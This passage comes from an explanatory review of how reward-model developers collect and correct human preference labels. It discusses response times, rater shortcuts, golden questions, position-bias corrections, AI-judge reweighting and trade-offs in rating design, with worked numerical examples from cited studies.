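Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, instead try to predict the choices of a new type of rater without retraining. They give a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, a few of the new rater's past comparisons and use it to predict the rater's next choice. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can fail at this if it is given only the choices, even with unlimited examples.

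The proof concerns how choices compress strong preferences. When two outputs differ by one unit of a single feature, raters with preference weights of 1, 2 and 4 have mean choices of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. The simplified transformer can only multiply mean choices by fixed numbers. If it multiplies by 2.16, it recovers the weight of 1 correctly but estimates the other two as 1.6 and 2.1. When outputs differ in several features, this uneven compression can also change which output the transformer predicts the rater will prefer. The ratio avoids this compression because it is proportional to v.

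Sun, Xu and Wei's theorem shows that, for some distributions of raters and features, one restricted transformer architecture can't use a fixed linear rule to recover a new rater's preferences from that rater's choices. They describe the result more broadly than the theorem supports, as showing that adaptation from choices is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers. Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the new rater's preferences, given enough of that rater's choices.

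This solution averages the choices and response times of several raters of the same type for each pair, so the developer has to know which raters share preferences before the transformer can adapt to them.

### Results with simulated times

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations. Li and colleagues simulated their bandit problem using three real-world datasets and misidentified the best option less often when they used response times. For weak preferences, response times added little but did no harm. Sawarni and colleagues ran synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, including one on preferences between images, and their method outperformed both the choice-only fit and the simpler loss. Echenique and colleagues simulated raters with varied tastes. As they added labels, their method's error kept falling after the Bradley-Terry fit's error had stopped improving.

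Kaufmann and colleagues generated response times in several ways and gave each group of labels its own speed. *ResponseRank* needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry fit to match its accuracy and strength estimates. The improvement was smallest when they simulated a drift-diffusion process. With 50 training comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model predicted 76.3% of new choices correctly and *ResponseRank* 77.7%. The accuracy of *ResponseRank* fell to 69.9% when they ranked all the times together, ignoring differences in speed, and to 67.2% when they shuffled the times at random, so using uninformative times can give worse predictions than using none.

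Sun, Xu and Wei found a similar tradeoff when they trained GPT-2, an old and small transformer language model, on simulated raters. Adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for rater types that were not in the training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for types that were.

Simulations can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether raters' response times follow those assumptions, especially when researchers generate the times from the same model that the method uses.

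### Results with human times

Sun, Xu and Wei also used recorded choices from 42 people. Each option contained two foods, and participants received one at random from the option they chose. The researchers held back a small group of participants as the new rater type and gave GPT-2 a few of that group's past choices.

| Past choices supplied | New type, choices only | New type, choices and times |
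|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

With 16 past choices, using response times improved accuracy by 7.4 points on the new group and by 3.5 points on familiar types. This is evidence that human response times contain information about preferences. But the participants were looking at foods, which people can take in much faster than two long outputs.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay. They wanted to estimate the average importance of money and delay without knowing who had made each choice. With 5,000 choices, the Bradley-Terry estimate was already close, at about 6.5 degrees from the target direction, but theirs was clearly closer, at about 3.6 degrees.

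The researchers computed the target from choices, by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and averaging the results. The test therefore shows that response times can partly replace knowing who made each choice, but not that they add information about average taste beyond what each person's own choices provide. The fits also scale each person's preferences by that person's boundary, so more cautious participants have more weight in the target.

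In the test closest to reward modelling, Kaufmann and colleagues applied *ResponseRank* to MultiPref, a dataset that records rating times. It contains four judgements of each pair, made by 227 crowdworkers on 5,323 prompts. Response time wasn't a useful measure of preference strength, even though the researchers compared times only within each rater's labels and between outputs of similar length.

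They suggest that the task itself may explain this. MultiPref's raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge each output on several qualities and justify their answers, so the recorded time may depend more on this extra work than on how close the two outputs were. A simpler task might make response time a better measure of preference strength, but dropping the written justification would also remove a reason for raters to read carefully.

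Other measures of strength worked better in the same experiment. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how many of the four raters agreed, the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary fit. Using raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.414). Measuring agreement is expensive because several people have to judge every pair, whereas recording response times costs almost nothing.

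### Reading time, breaks, expired tasks and careless clicks

In real rating work, recorded times include much besides the time spent weighing the two outputs. Reading time is the easiest addition to predict. Suppose one unit of time is a minute, and two pairs both have v = 0.5 and a boundary of 2, so weighing takes 3.05 minutes on average. At 240 words a minute, reading two 100-word outputs adds 50 seconds, and reading two 500-word outputs adds 4 minutes 10 seconds. Without a correction for reading time, the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.20 for the short pair and 0.11 for the long one. Preferences between long outputs then seem about half as strong as equal preferences between short ones.

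Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the delay before weighing may depend on the text. They report that their loss is not very sensitive to errors in the assumed delay, but a difference of over three minutes is large compared with the weighing time. Echenique and colleagues extend their method to estimate a constant delay. For long outputs, they suggest adding length as a feature that affects the evidence rate. This seems inadequate, because two equally long outputs slow the rater down without favouring either one. *ResponseRank* can limit its comparisons to pairs of similar length, but that wasn't enough to make MultiPref's times useful.

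The mouse-tracking study described earlier found that raters skipped the later parts of answers, so if a developer estimated reading time from word count and subtracted it from response time, they would subtract too much.

Breaks distort methods based on average times the most. If 20 labels take 3 minutes each on average and a rater leaves for an hour during one of them, the mean doubles to 6 minutes, and a ratio that divides by the mean halves. *ResponseRank* only moves that label to the bottom of its ranking. Echenique and colleagues give slow answers weights close to zero, so a break removes almost all of that label's influence and leaves the others unchanged.

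A countdown distorts the ratio in the opposite direction because it removes the slowest answers. With a constant boundary, the choice doesn't depend on the response time, so removing slow answers shortens the mean time but leaves the win rate unchanged. The table uses a boundary of 2 and a countdown that discards every answer that takes longer than 4 units of time.

| Evidence rate v | Answers lost | True ratio | Ratio after the countdown |
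|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 34% | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The strongest preference should appear four times as strong as the weakest, but after the countdown it appears only 2.6 times as strong. *ResponseRank* orders the remaining answers correctly but loses many of the weak preferences.

Weighting each choice by its time handles expired tasks well if the platform counts them. At v = 0.5, averaging only the answers that arrived in time gives 0.66. Counting each expired task as zero gives 0.495, because the lost answers would have contributed almost nothing. The boundary estimate is also unaffected, because the share of surviving answers divides both averages in its formula and cancels out.

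These calculations assume that raters carry on as usual until the countdown ends, but raters who see the deadline coming may accept weaker evidence or guess. A boundary that falls over time also undermines the ratio, because its derivation assumes that raters always stop at the same total evidence. The snack experiments described earlier gave mixed results on whether boundaries fall even without a deadline.

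Careless clicks are also fast, but random ones barely change the ratio of mean choice to mean time. Suppose 10% of answers to a pair with v = 0.5 and a boundary of 2 are random clicks after 0.1 units of time. They reduce the mean choice and the mean time by almost the same proportion, so the ratio stays at about 0.25, while the log-odds fall from 2 to 1.68. If the careless raters instead wait as long as everyone else before guessing, the ratio falls to 0.225.

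The same clicks can badly distort an estimate that gives fast answers large weights. With a boundary of 1, a click at 0.1 units has a weight of 9. If 5% of answers were such clicks and all favoured the longer output, they would add 0.45 to its estimated advantage, almost as much as a real evidence rate of 0.5 would. Clicks also distort the boundary estimate. Suppose there are 5,000 labels of equally good outputs and λ is about 25, following the formula Echenique and colleagues used in their experiments. If 1% of the answers are clicks at 0.05 units, the estimated boundary falls from 1 to about 0.59.

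Differences in caution cause a related error. Echenique and colleagues show that when raters' decision boundaries vary, the estimated boundary approaches the lowest in the group, so a few hasty raters can determine it. They suggest estimating separate boundaries for groups that the developer can identify, such as raters using different interfaces.

*ResponseRank* limits the damage from a rater who is always careless, because that rater's times never affect how anyone else's labels are ranked. The careless rater's random choices still enter the training data. A usually careful rater who occasionally clicks immediately is a bigger problem, because those clicks are ranked as the strongest preferences.

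### Raters who know they are timed

These methods treat response time as a by-product of making a choice. If raters learn that fast answers count for more, they can answer quickly to increase their influence. Under the weights in the earlier table, a choice made after 0.25 units counts about 19 times as much as one made after a full unit. A rater with strong political opinions could click immediately on political prompts and take longer over the rest. Participants in the food experiment had no such incentive, since they were choosing what they might receive.

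*ResponseRank* is harder to exploit in this way because a rater can't make every choice the fastest in a ranking. But the rater can still decide which preferences to put at the top.

Raters may also slow down to look careful, as those on the OpenAI projects described earlier had reason to. Suppose a rater with a boundary of 2 decides normally but waits one extra unit before submitting each answer. The ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.19 at v = 0.5, and from 0.50 to 0.33 at v = 1, so it falls more for strong preferences. A constant wait doesn't change the order of response times, which *ResponseRank* uses. If the rater instead submits every answer at the five-minute mark, the times contain no information about preferences.

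Raters who don't want to influence the result may still hurry because they know someone is measuring their speed. If this lowers their boundary equally on every pair, the ratios all rise by the same factor and the ranking of outputs stays the same. The ranking may change if raters save time mainly on long outputs. A developer could record times without using them to set pay or judge performance, which would remove some of the incentive to manipulate the times. But many of the raters in the earlier reports already worked under time targets, so their times would reflect the target as well as their preferences.

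## Checks, reweighting and changes to the rating task

Besides recording response times, developers can look for shortcuts by planting test comparisons among the ordinary ones, correct the labels statistically, or change the task to make shortcuts less tempting.

### Repeated and reversed comparisons

The table shows how five imaginary raters would do on three kinds of planted comparison. In the first two columns, both outputs are acceptable but one is better. The test question pairs a good output with a plainly bad one, shown in random order.

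| Rater's habit | Same choice when the pair returns | Same choice when the outputs swap places | Right on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares carefully, picks the better output 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks on the left | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Takes the first acceptable output | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Picks the more confident output | 100% | 100% | 100% if the good output sounds more confident |

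When a comparison is repeated exactly, the careful rater looks worse than the three who follow a fixed habit. Swapping the outputs exposes two of those three. The third, who judges by tone, passes every check unless the developer writes a test question in which the confident output is wrong.

A few repeats are not enough to judge an individual rater. *Video2World* (2026), a test of coding agents, included 12 unannounced repeats, each at least eight questions after the original and in a newly randomised order. The raters answered consistently in 8 of the 12, which is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 86%. The researchers sensibly excluded nobody on this basis. Raters in the three-day retest described earlier repeated their choice 68% of the time, so a typical one would fail a single repeat about one time in three. Distinguishing such a rater from someone guessing, with a 5% chance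 of error each way, would take about 80 repeats.

Some pairs are also harder to answer consistently than others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of repeated choices between patients, estimates each participant's priorities from the scenarios that appeared only once. It then uses those priorities to score both patients in each repeated scenario, and counts the scenario as more difficult the closer the two scores are. A developer could use a similar measure to avoid blaming raters for changing their minds about nearly equal outputs.

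Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. When one person scored two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

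In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and output were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them and had made one up on the spot in 14. They attributed four to failures of the rating process, such as not reading carefully. These are interpretations, since carelessly moving a slider could also turn a 10 into a 100. But Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, so such checks don't catch all of it.

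Removing inconsistent raters can change the results a good deal. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. However, someone who scores nearly everything 100 will be consistent almost automatically, so the filter may partly select strict people rather than careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

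Repeats also can't reveal a rater who misreads the question in the same way every time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gave raters some outputs that answered a different prompt from the one on the screen. The raters marked these down for factual accuracy too, although an irrelevant statement can be true. They seem to have let their overall impression affect their answers about facts, and a rater could do the same when rating an output a second time.

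### Minimum times and test questions

A minimum-time filter discards labels that arrive too quickly, but a rater who knows the minimum can wait before submitting. Someone reading 240 words a minute could pass a one-minute minimum on two 500-word outputs after reading less than a quarter of the text. A four-minute minimum would catch most people who skipped large parts, but it would also discard a correct choice made in ten seconds because one output refused to answer. Quick choices come disproportionately from pairs with large gaps in quality, so a strict filter removes some of the most reliable labels.

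Questions with known answers, often called golden questions, measure accuracy more directly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater whose effort the employer can't see. If θ is the share of comparisons on which the rater makes an effort, then

P(A chosen) = θ × p + (1 − θ) × 1/2,

where p is the chance that an attentive rater chooses A. In an alternative version, θ multiplies the reward gap, which makes it an attention multiplier between 0 and 1.

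Suppose attentive raters get 95% of the golden questions right and guessers get 50%. A rater who gets 77% right has an estimated θ of (0.77 − 0.5)/0.45, or 0.6. Liu and colleagues study a scheme in which the employer pays everyone a base wage and adds a bonus if this estimate is high enough. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, an attentive rater earns the bonus 99% of the time and a guesser about 5% of the time.

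A longer test measures effort more precisely, but raters can respond by relaxing until they are just above the pass mark. If effort were fixed, the randomness in who gets the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. Liu and colleagues prove that when raters choose their effort, this randomness falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), even under the best scheme of this kind. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore cuts it by a little more than half. The remaining randomness costs the employer money because people who dislike risk want extra pay for an uncertain bonus.

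The theory suggests two requirements for a good golden question. Attentive people should agree on the answer, since an unexpected answer on a matter of taste isn't evidence of inattention. The question should also look like the ordinary ones, so that raters treat it the same way. Liu and colleagues find candidates by choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They recommend using from a few tens to a hundred questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

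In a test of the idea, 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, each chose the safer of two outputs nine times. Two of the nine were golden questions, which are test questions, and these decided a bonus worth half the base pay. For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like ordinary ones. The others got the same questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

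| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones by 11 points instead of 7. With only 45 people in each group, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also had no group without test questions, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

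Golden questions chosen in this way are poor at detecting hurried raters, because a reward model is most confident when the obvious features all favour one output, and hurried raters get those pairs right too. If the model learned a preference for length from earlier hurried raters, it may even select questions that can be answered correctly by picking the longer output. To catch raters who stop reading early, a developer could put a serious error near the end of an otherwise good output.

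Raters who recognise test items may save their effort for them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies this problem where people check an AI system's suggestions. It finds that real mistakes from the system's past are the hardest tests to recognise, because they look like any other suggestion. Artificial mistakes are easier to produce in large numbers but may have a recognisable pattern. A rater's effort depends on how likely they think it is that a task is a test. Even if a fifth of tasks are tests, they give a rater no reason to read a task carefully when the rater is sure it isn't one.

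### Correcting for position

Once developers have found a habit, they can try to remove its effect from the labels. Suppose A wins 75% of comparisons when it appears first and 60% when it appears second. The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.41. Statisticians who rank sports teams add a constant to the Bradley-Terry model for playing at home, an extension that *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) also mentions. Applied to display order, it gives

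reward gap + position term = 1.10

reward gap − position term = 0.41,

so the gap is 0.75 and the position term is 0.35. The developer includes the position term while fitting the reward model and leaves it out when scoring new outputs.

With a balanced order the correction hardly matters, since the gap is 0.73 without it and 0.75 with it. But if A appears first in nine comparisons out of ten, raters choose it 73.5% of the time overall and the uncorrected gap is 1.02, while the corrected gap is still 0.75. Raters can also differ in their habits, and Toloka's software tool *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry* estimates each worker's skill and tendency to choose the left-hand item.

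A constant position term can't fully correct for raters choosing the first satisfactory output. In an earlier example, raters took the first of two acceptable outputs in 60% of judgements and otherwise picked A 90% of the time. A won 96% of comparisons when it came first and 36% when it came second. The same two equations give a gap of 1.30, which is better than the uncorrected 0.66 but well short of the true 2.20. The correction falls short because the term adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of every comparison, while these raters don't compare the outputs at all in 60% of judgements and are unaffected by order in the rest.

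One constant also can't suit every pair, since this habit makes order matter only when both outputs are acceptable.

A formula that matches the habit does better. The overall share of 66% combines 60% of judgements that favour each output equally with 40% that choose A with some probability q, so

0.66 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × q.

This gives q = 0.9 and recovers the gap of 2.20. But the developer has to know that both outputs are acceptable and that raters follow this rule. If raters instead read both outputs and lean towards the first, the correction exaggerates the gap.

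### A separate multiplier for each rater or comparison

Another correction gives careless raters less influence. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates each rater's competence together with the rewards by letting the attention multiplier β differ between raters. If one rater's log-odds are consistently twice another's on the same pairs, the first rater's β is twice as large. The choices determine only the ratios between raters' β values, not their absolute sizes.

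This works best when raters want the same things. Someone with unusual tastes disagrees with the group about as often as someone who guesses, and may get the same low multiplier. A rater who gets difficult pairs can also look careless. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses this second problem by also estimating how difficult each item is and how easy it is to guess, though its method is for sorting items into categories rather than for preferences.

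A single multiplier per rater also can't represent someone who checks code carefully but skims essays. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. They report that their preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, work of this kind sets β from signals such as clicks and time spent, or from a model's prediction of how hard the comparison is.

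The first section's example of two programs shows how this could help. The true reward gap was 2.2, but most raters missed the fault, so the fitted gap was 0.32. A developer who knew that β was 0.147 for this pair could divide 0.32 by it to recover the true gap. But an estimate of 0.3 would give only 1.1, and an estimate of 0.05 would give 6.5. Dividing by a small number also magnifies any bias in the labels. If raters' liking for long outputs adds 0.3 to the log-odds, dividing by 0.147 would turn that into a reward difference of about 2.

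### Letting an AI judge weight the labels

Horter and colleagues object that a low β for a whole comparison also weakens the labels of people who judged it well. They set β separately for each label, depending on which output the rater chose. A language model reads the prompt and both outputs and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − D))),

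where c is the cutoff at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls.

Suppose three raters choose B and one chooses A, so the ordinary fitted gap is 1.1 in B's favour. The judge gives D = 0.9 to the choice of B and 0.2 to the choice of A. If k is 10 and c is 0.5, β is 0.018 for each label for B and 0.95 for the label for A. The single label for A now outweighs the other three, and the fitted gap becomes about 3.7 in A's favour. If the judge was wrong and B is better, the correction has reversed a correct ranking.

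Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke well-known mistakes. In one example, people read about a politically active woman and think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The questions came from two datasets, BRU, with 205 questions, and CogBias, with about 29,000. The researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one and, without using human raters, marked the biased one as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

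| Dataset | Correct before training | Correct after training, fixed β | Correct after training, β from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogBias | 42.4% | about 2% | 67.6% |
| BRU | about 41% | 9–10% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the untrained model is clear for CogBias but not for BRU, which had only 21 test questions. In CogBias, the method still reached 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one. Training had no significant effect on a separate truthfulness test.

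The comparison with a fixed β makes the method look stronger than it is. A fixed multiplier changes the size of the fitted gaps but not which answer the majority prefers, so it could not have reversed a three-to-one majority. A more demanding test would train a reward model directly on the judge's choice of the better answer. The researchers also used examples with known answers to choose k and c, and 20 more for each type of bias in CogBias to correct the judge where it tended to be wrong.

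The final model's gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 types of bias in CogBias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model. For the four types that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the weights still helped more than they hurt. But they calculated this from the weights without retraining the model. Random noise is also easier to tolerate than consistent error, since a judge that consistently mistakes long answers for careful ones would skew every weight in the same direction.

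The method is promising but untested on hurried human labels. A language model can read two long outputs in full and may notice an error that tired raters missed. However, the simulated labels reflected predictable reasoning errors rather than a failure to read the text. It is also unclear what three human raters add if a developer trusts the judge enough to let it overrule them.

Two other methods depend less on weighting individual labels. *One Bias After Another* (2026) changes the reward model to reduce a chosen bias. The method uses few labelled examples, but the developer must know which bias to look for. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt simulated unreliable feedback with small language models and with people short of time. They favour improving the example answers that a language model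 learns to imitate, rather than training the model directly on unreliable comparisons.

### Giving hard pairs more time

None of these corrections can recover a difference that no rater saw. A developer can instead move rating time from easy pairs to hard ones without increasing the total. For example, 800 easy comparisons at three minutes each and 200 hard ones at 13 minutes each take 5,000 minutes, the same as 1,000 comparisons at five minutes each.

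The 200 are hard to find. If developers send pairs for a second look when the first raters disagree, they will find pairs whose responses are close and some pairs with hidden differences. They will miss pairs where nearly everyone took the same shortcut, because those raters agreed. Choosing some pairs by their content, such as code, medical claims or citations, would be safer, whatever the first votes were.

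Sun and colleagues suggest making comparisons easier by pairing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in value. If reward gaps multiplied by β follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raters label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the spread of the gaps raises this to about 78%, the same as doubling β would. But raters then have to read two prompts and compare different kinds of response, such as a good poem and a good tax calculation.

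### An "unsure" option

An "unsure" button lets raters say they haven't found a difference. Its effect depends on how the developer handles those answers. In the example of the two programs, one rater in five finds the fault and picks A 90% of the time. If all the others press "unsure" and the developer leaves their answers out, A wins 90% of the remaining labels and the gap returns to its full 2.2. If the developer counts each "unsure" as half a win for each program, A's share is 58%, the same as if those raters had guessed. *Video2World* scores "equivalent" answers this way, which is reasonable when raters have actually found the two items equal.

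The raters who missed the fault may press "equivalent" in good faith, since the programs look equally good to them. So a project could offer separate answers for "these are equally good" and "I couldn't check". This works only if raters know what they haven't checked. If "I couldn't check" paid the full fee, it would also attract raters who would otherwise have read the outputs.

### Asking for reasons

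Requiring raters to give reasons makes it harder for them to click without reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in two long outputs and ticked reasons for each. They also chose the better output and briefly explained why. This took 455 seconds a pair, compared with 419 for a plain choice, excluding unusually long or short times. The extra work added only 9% to the time, probably because raters spent most of it reading the outputs. Even the plain choice took about seven minutes, longer than the five-minute limits that some raters reported.

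The highlights can also serve as training data. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each disliked passage in turn, and treated each new version as better than the one before. In later comparisons by four people, a model trained on these successive versions had an Elo score (a rating based on wins and losses) 169 points above one trained on the raters' choices alone. That lead corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons between the two, but its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The improvement came from the rewritten text, so the experiment doesn't show that highlighting made anyone's choices more accurate. Raters' agreement was only moderate on which output was better and negligible on which passages to mark.

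Highlights might also show how far people read. If a rater marks passages throughout most outputs but never in the second half of long ones, the rater probably stopped reading early. A written explanation is weaker evidence because a chatbot can produce one.

More structured rating tasks don't always produce better ratings. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people identified known differences in quality faster and more accurately by comparing outputs than by scoring them against expert-written rubrics. But about 66% of the comparisons' success above chance was associated with output length. The better outputs were usually longer, so the study could not determine how much of this association came from a bias toward length.

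### How many outputs to show

A rater who scores one output at a time has less to read for each judgement. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing two captions was not significantly faster than rating one, although the eight participants found comparing more natural. A rating took only about ten seconds, much of it spent reading, and comparing two captions means reading about twice as much.

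Showing several outputs together can save time when they share a source text. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators saw one to four versions of a Japanese translation at once, marked the errors in each and scored each from 0 to 100. The table gives differences in points, where lower is better. Stability measures how well a ranking of the translation systems from part of the data matches the full ranking, with 1 as a perfect match.

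| Versions on screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between translators | Difference when one translator repeats | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Showing three versions together gave the best balance, with 31% less time per segment than showing one and the closest agreement between translators. Individual translators were most consistent with four versions, but only one of the six asked wanted to handle that many. A translation's position had very little effect on its score, and a stronger translation on the same screen lowered the scores of the others by only about half a point.

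Zouhar and colleagues didn't test chatbot outputs, where the time saved would probably be smaller because a short prompt takes little time to reread. At 240 words a minute, three 500-word outputs take 6 minutes 15 seconds to read, and nine take almost 19 minutes. Raters who have to rank nine long outputs under a short time limit will therefore almost certainly skim.

### More labels or longer judgements

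Suppose a developer has 75 minutes of rating time for a pair and decides by majority vote. That allows 15 five-minute judgements or five 15-minute judgements. The accuracies of individual raters in this table are made up.

| Kind of pair | One quick rater right | One slow rater right | Majority of 15 quick raters right | Majority of 5 slow raters right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious difference | 85% | 90% | over 99% | 99% |
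| Subtle difference | 62% | 73% | 83% | 87% |
| Hidden error in the more confident output | 45% | 73% | 35% | 87% |

For the first two kinds of pair, the choice hardly matters. In the last row, extra quick labels make the result worse because most quick raters prefer the wrong output. The same reasoning applies when a reward model pools single labels from many similar pairs instead of taking a vote on one. In that case, quick labels have another advantage, which is that they cover three times as many prompts.

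*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examines this tradeoff for classification models and compares methods under several assumptions about label costs. For preference labels, a developer also needs to know how much the extra ten minutes improve accuracy on each kind of pair. If slow raters found the hidden error no more often than quick ones, the money for longer judgements would be better spent on people or tools able to find it.
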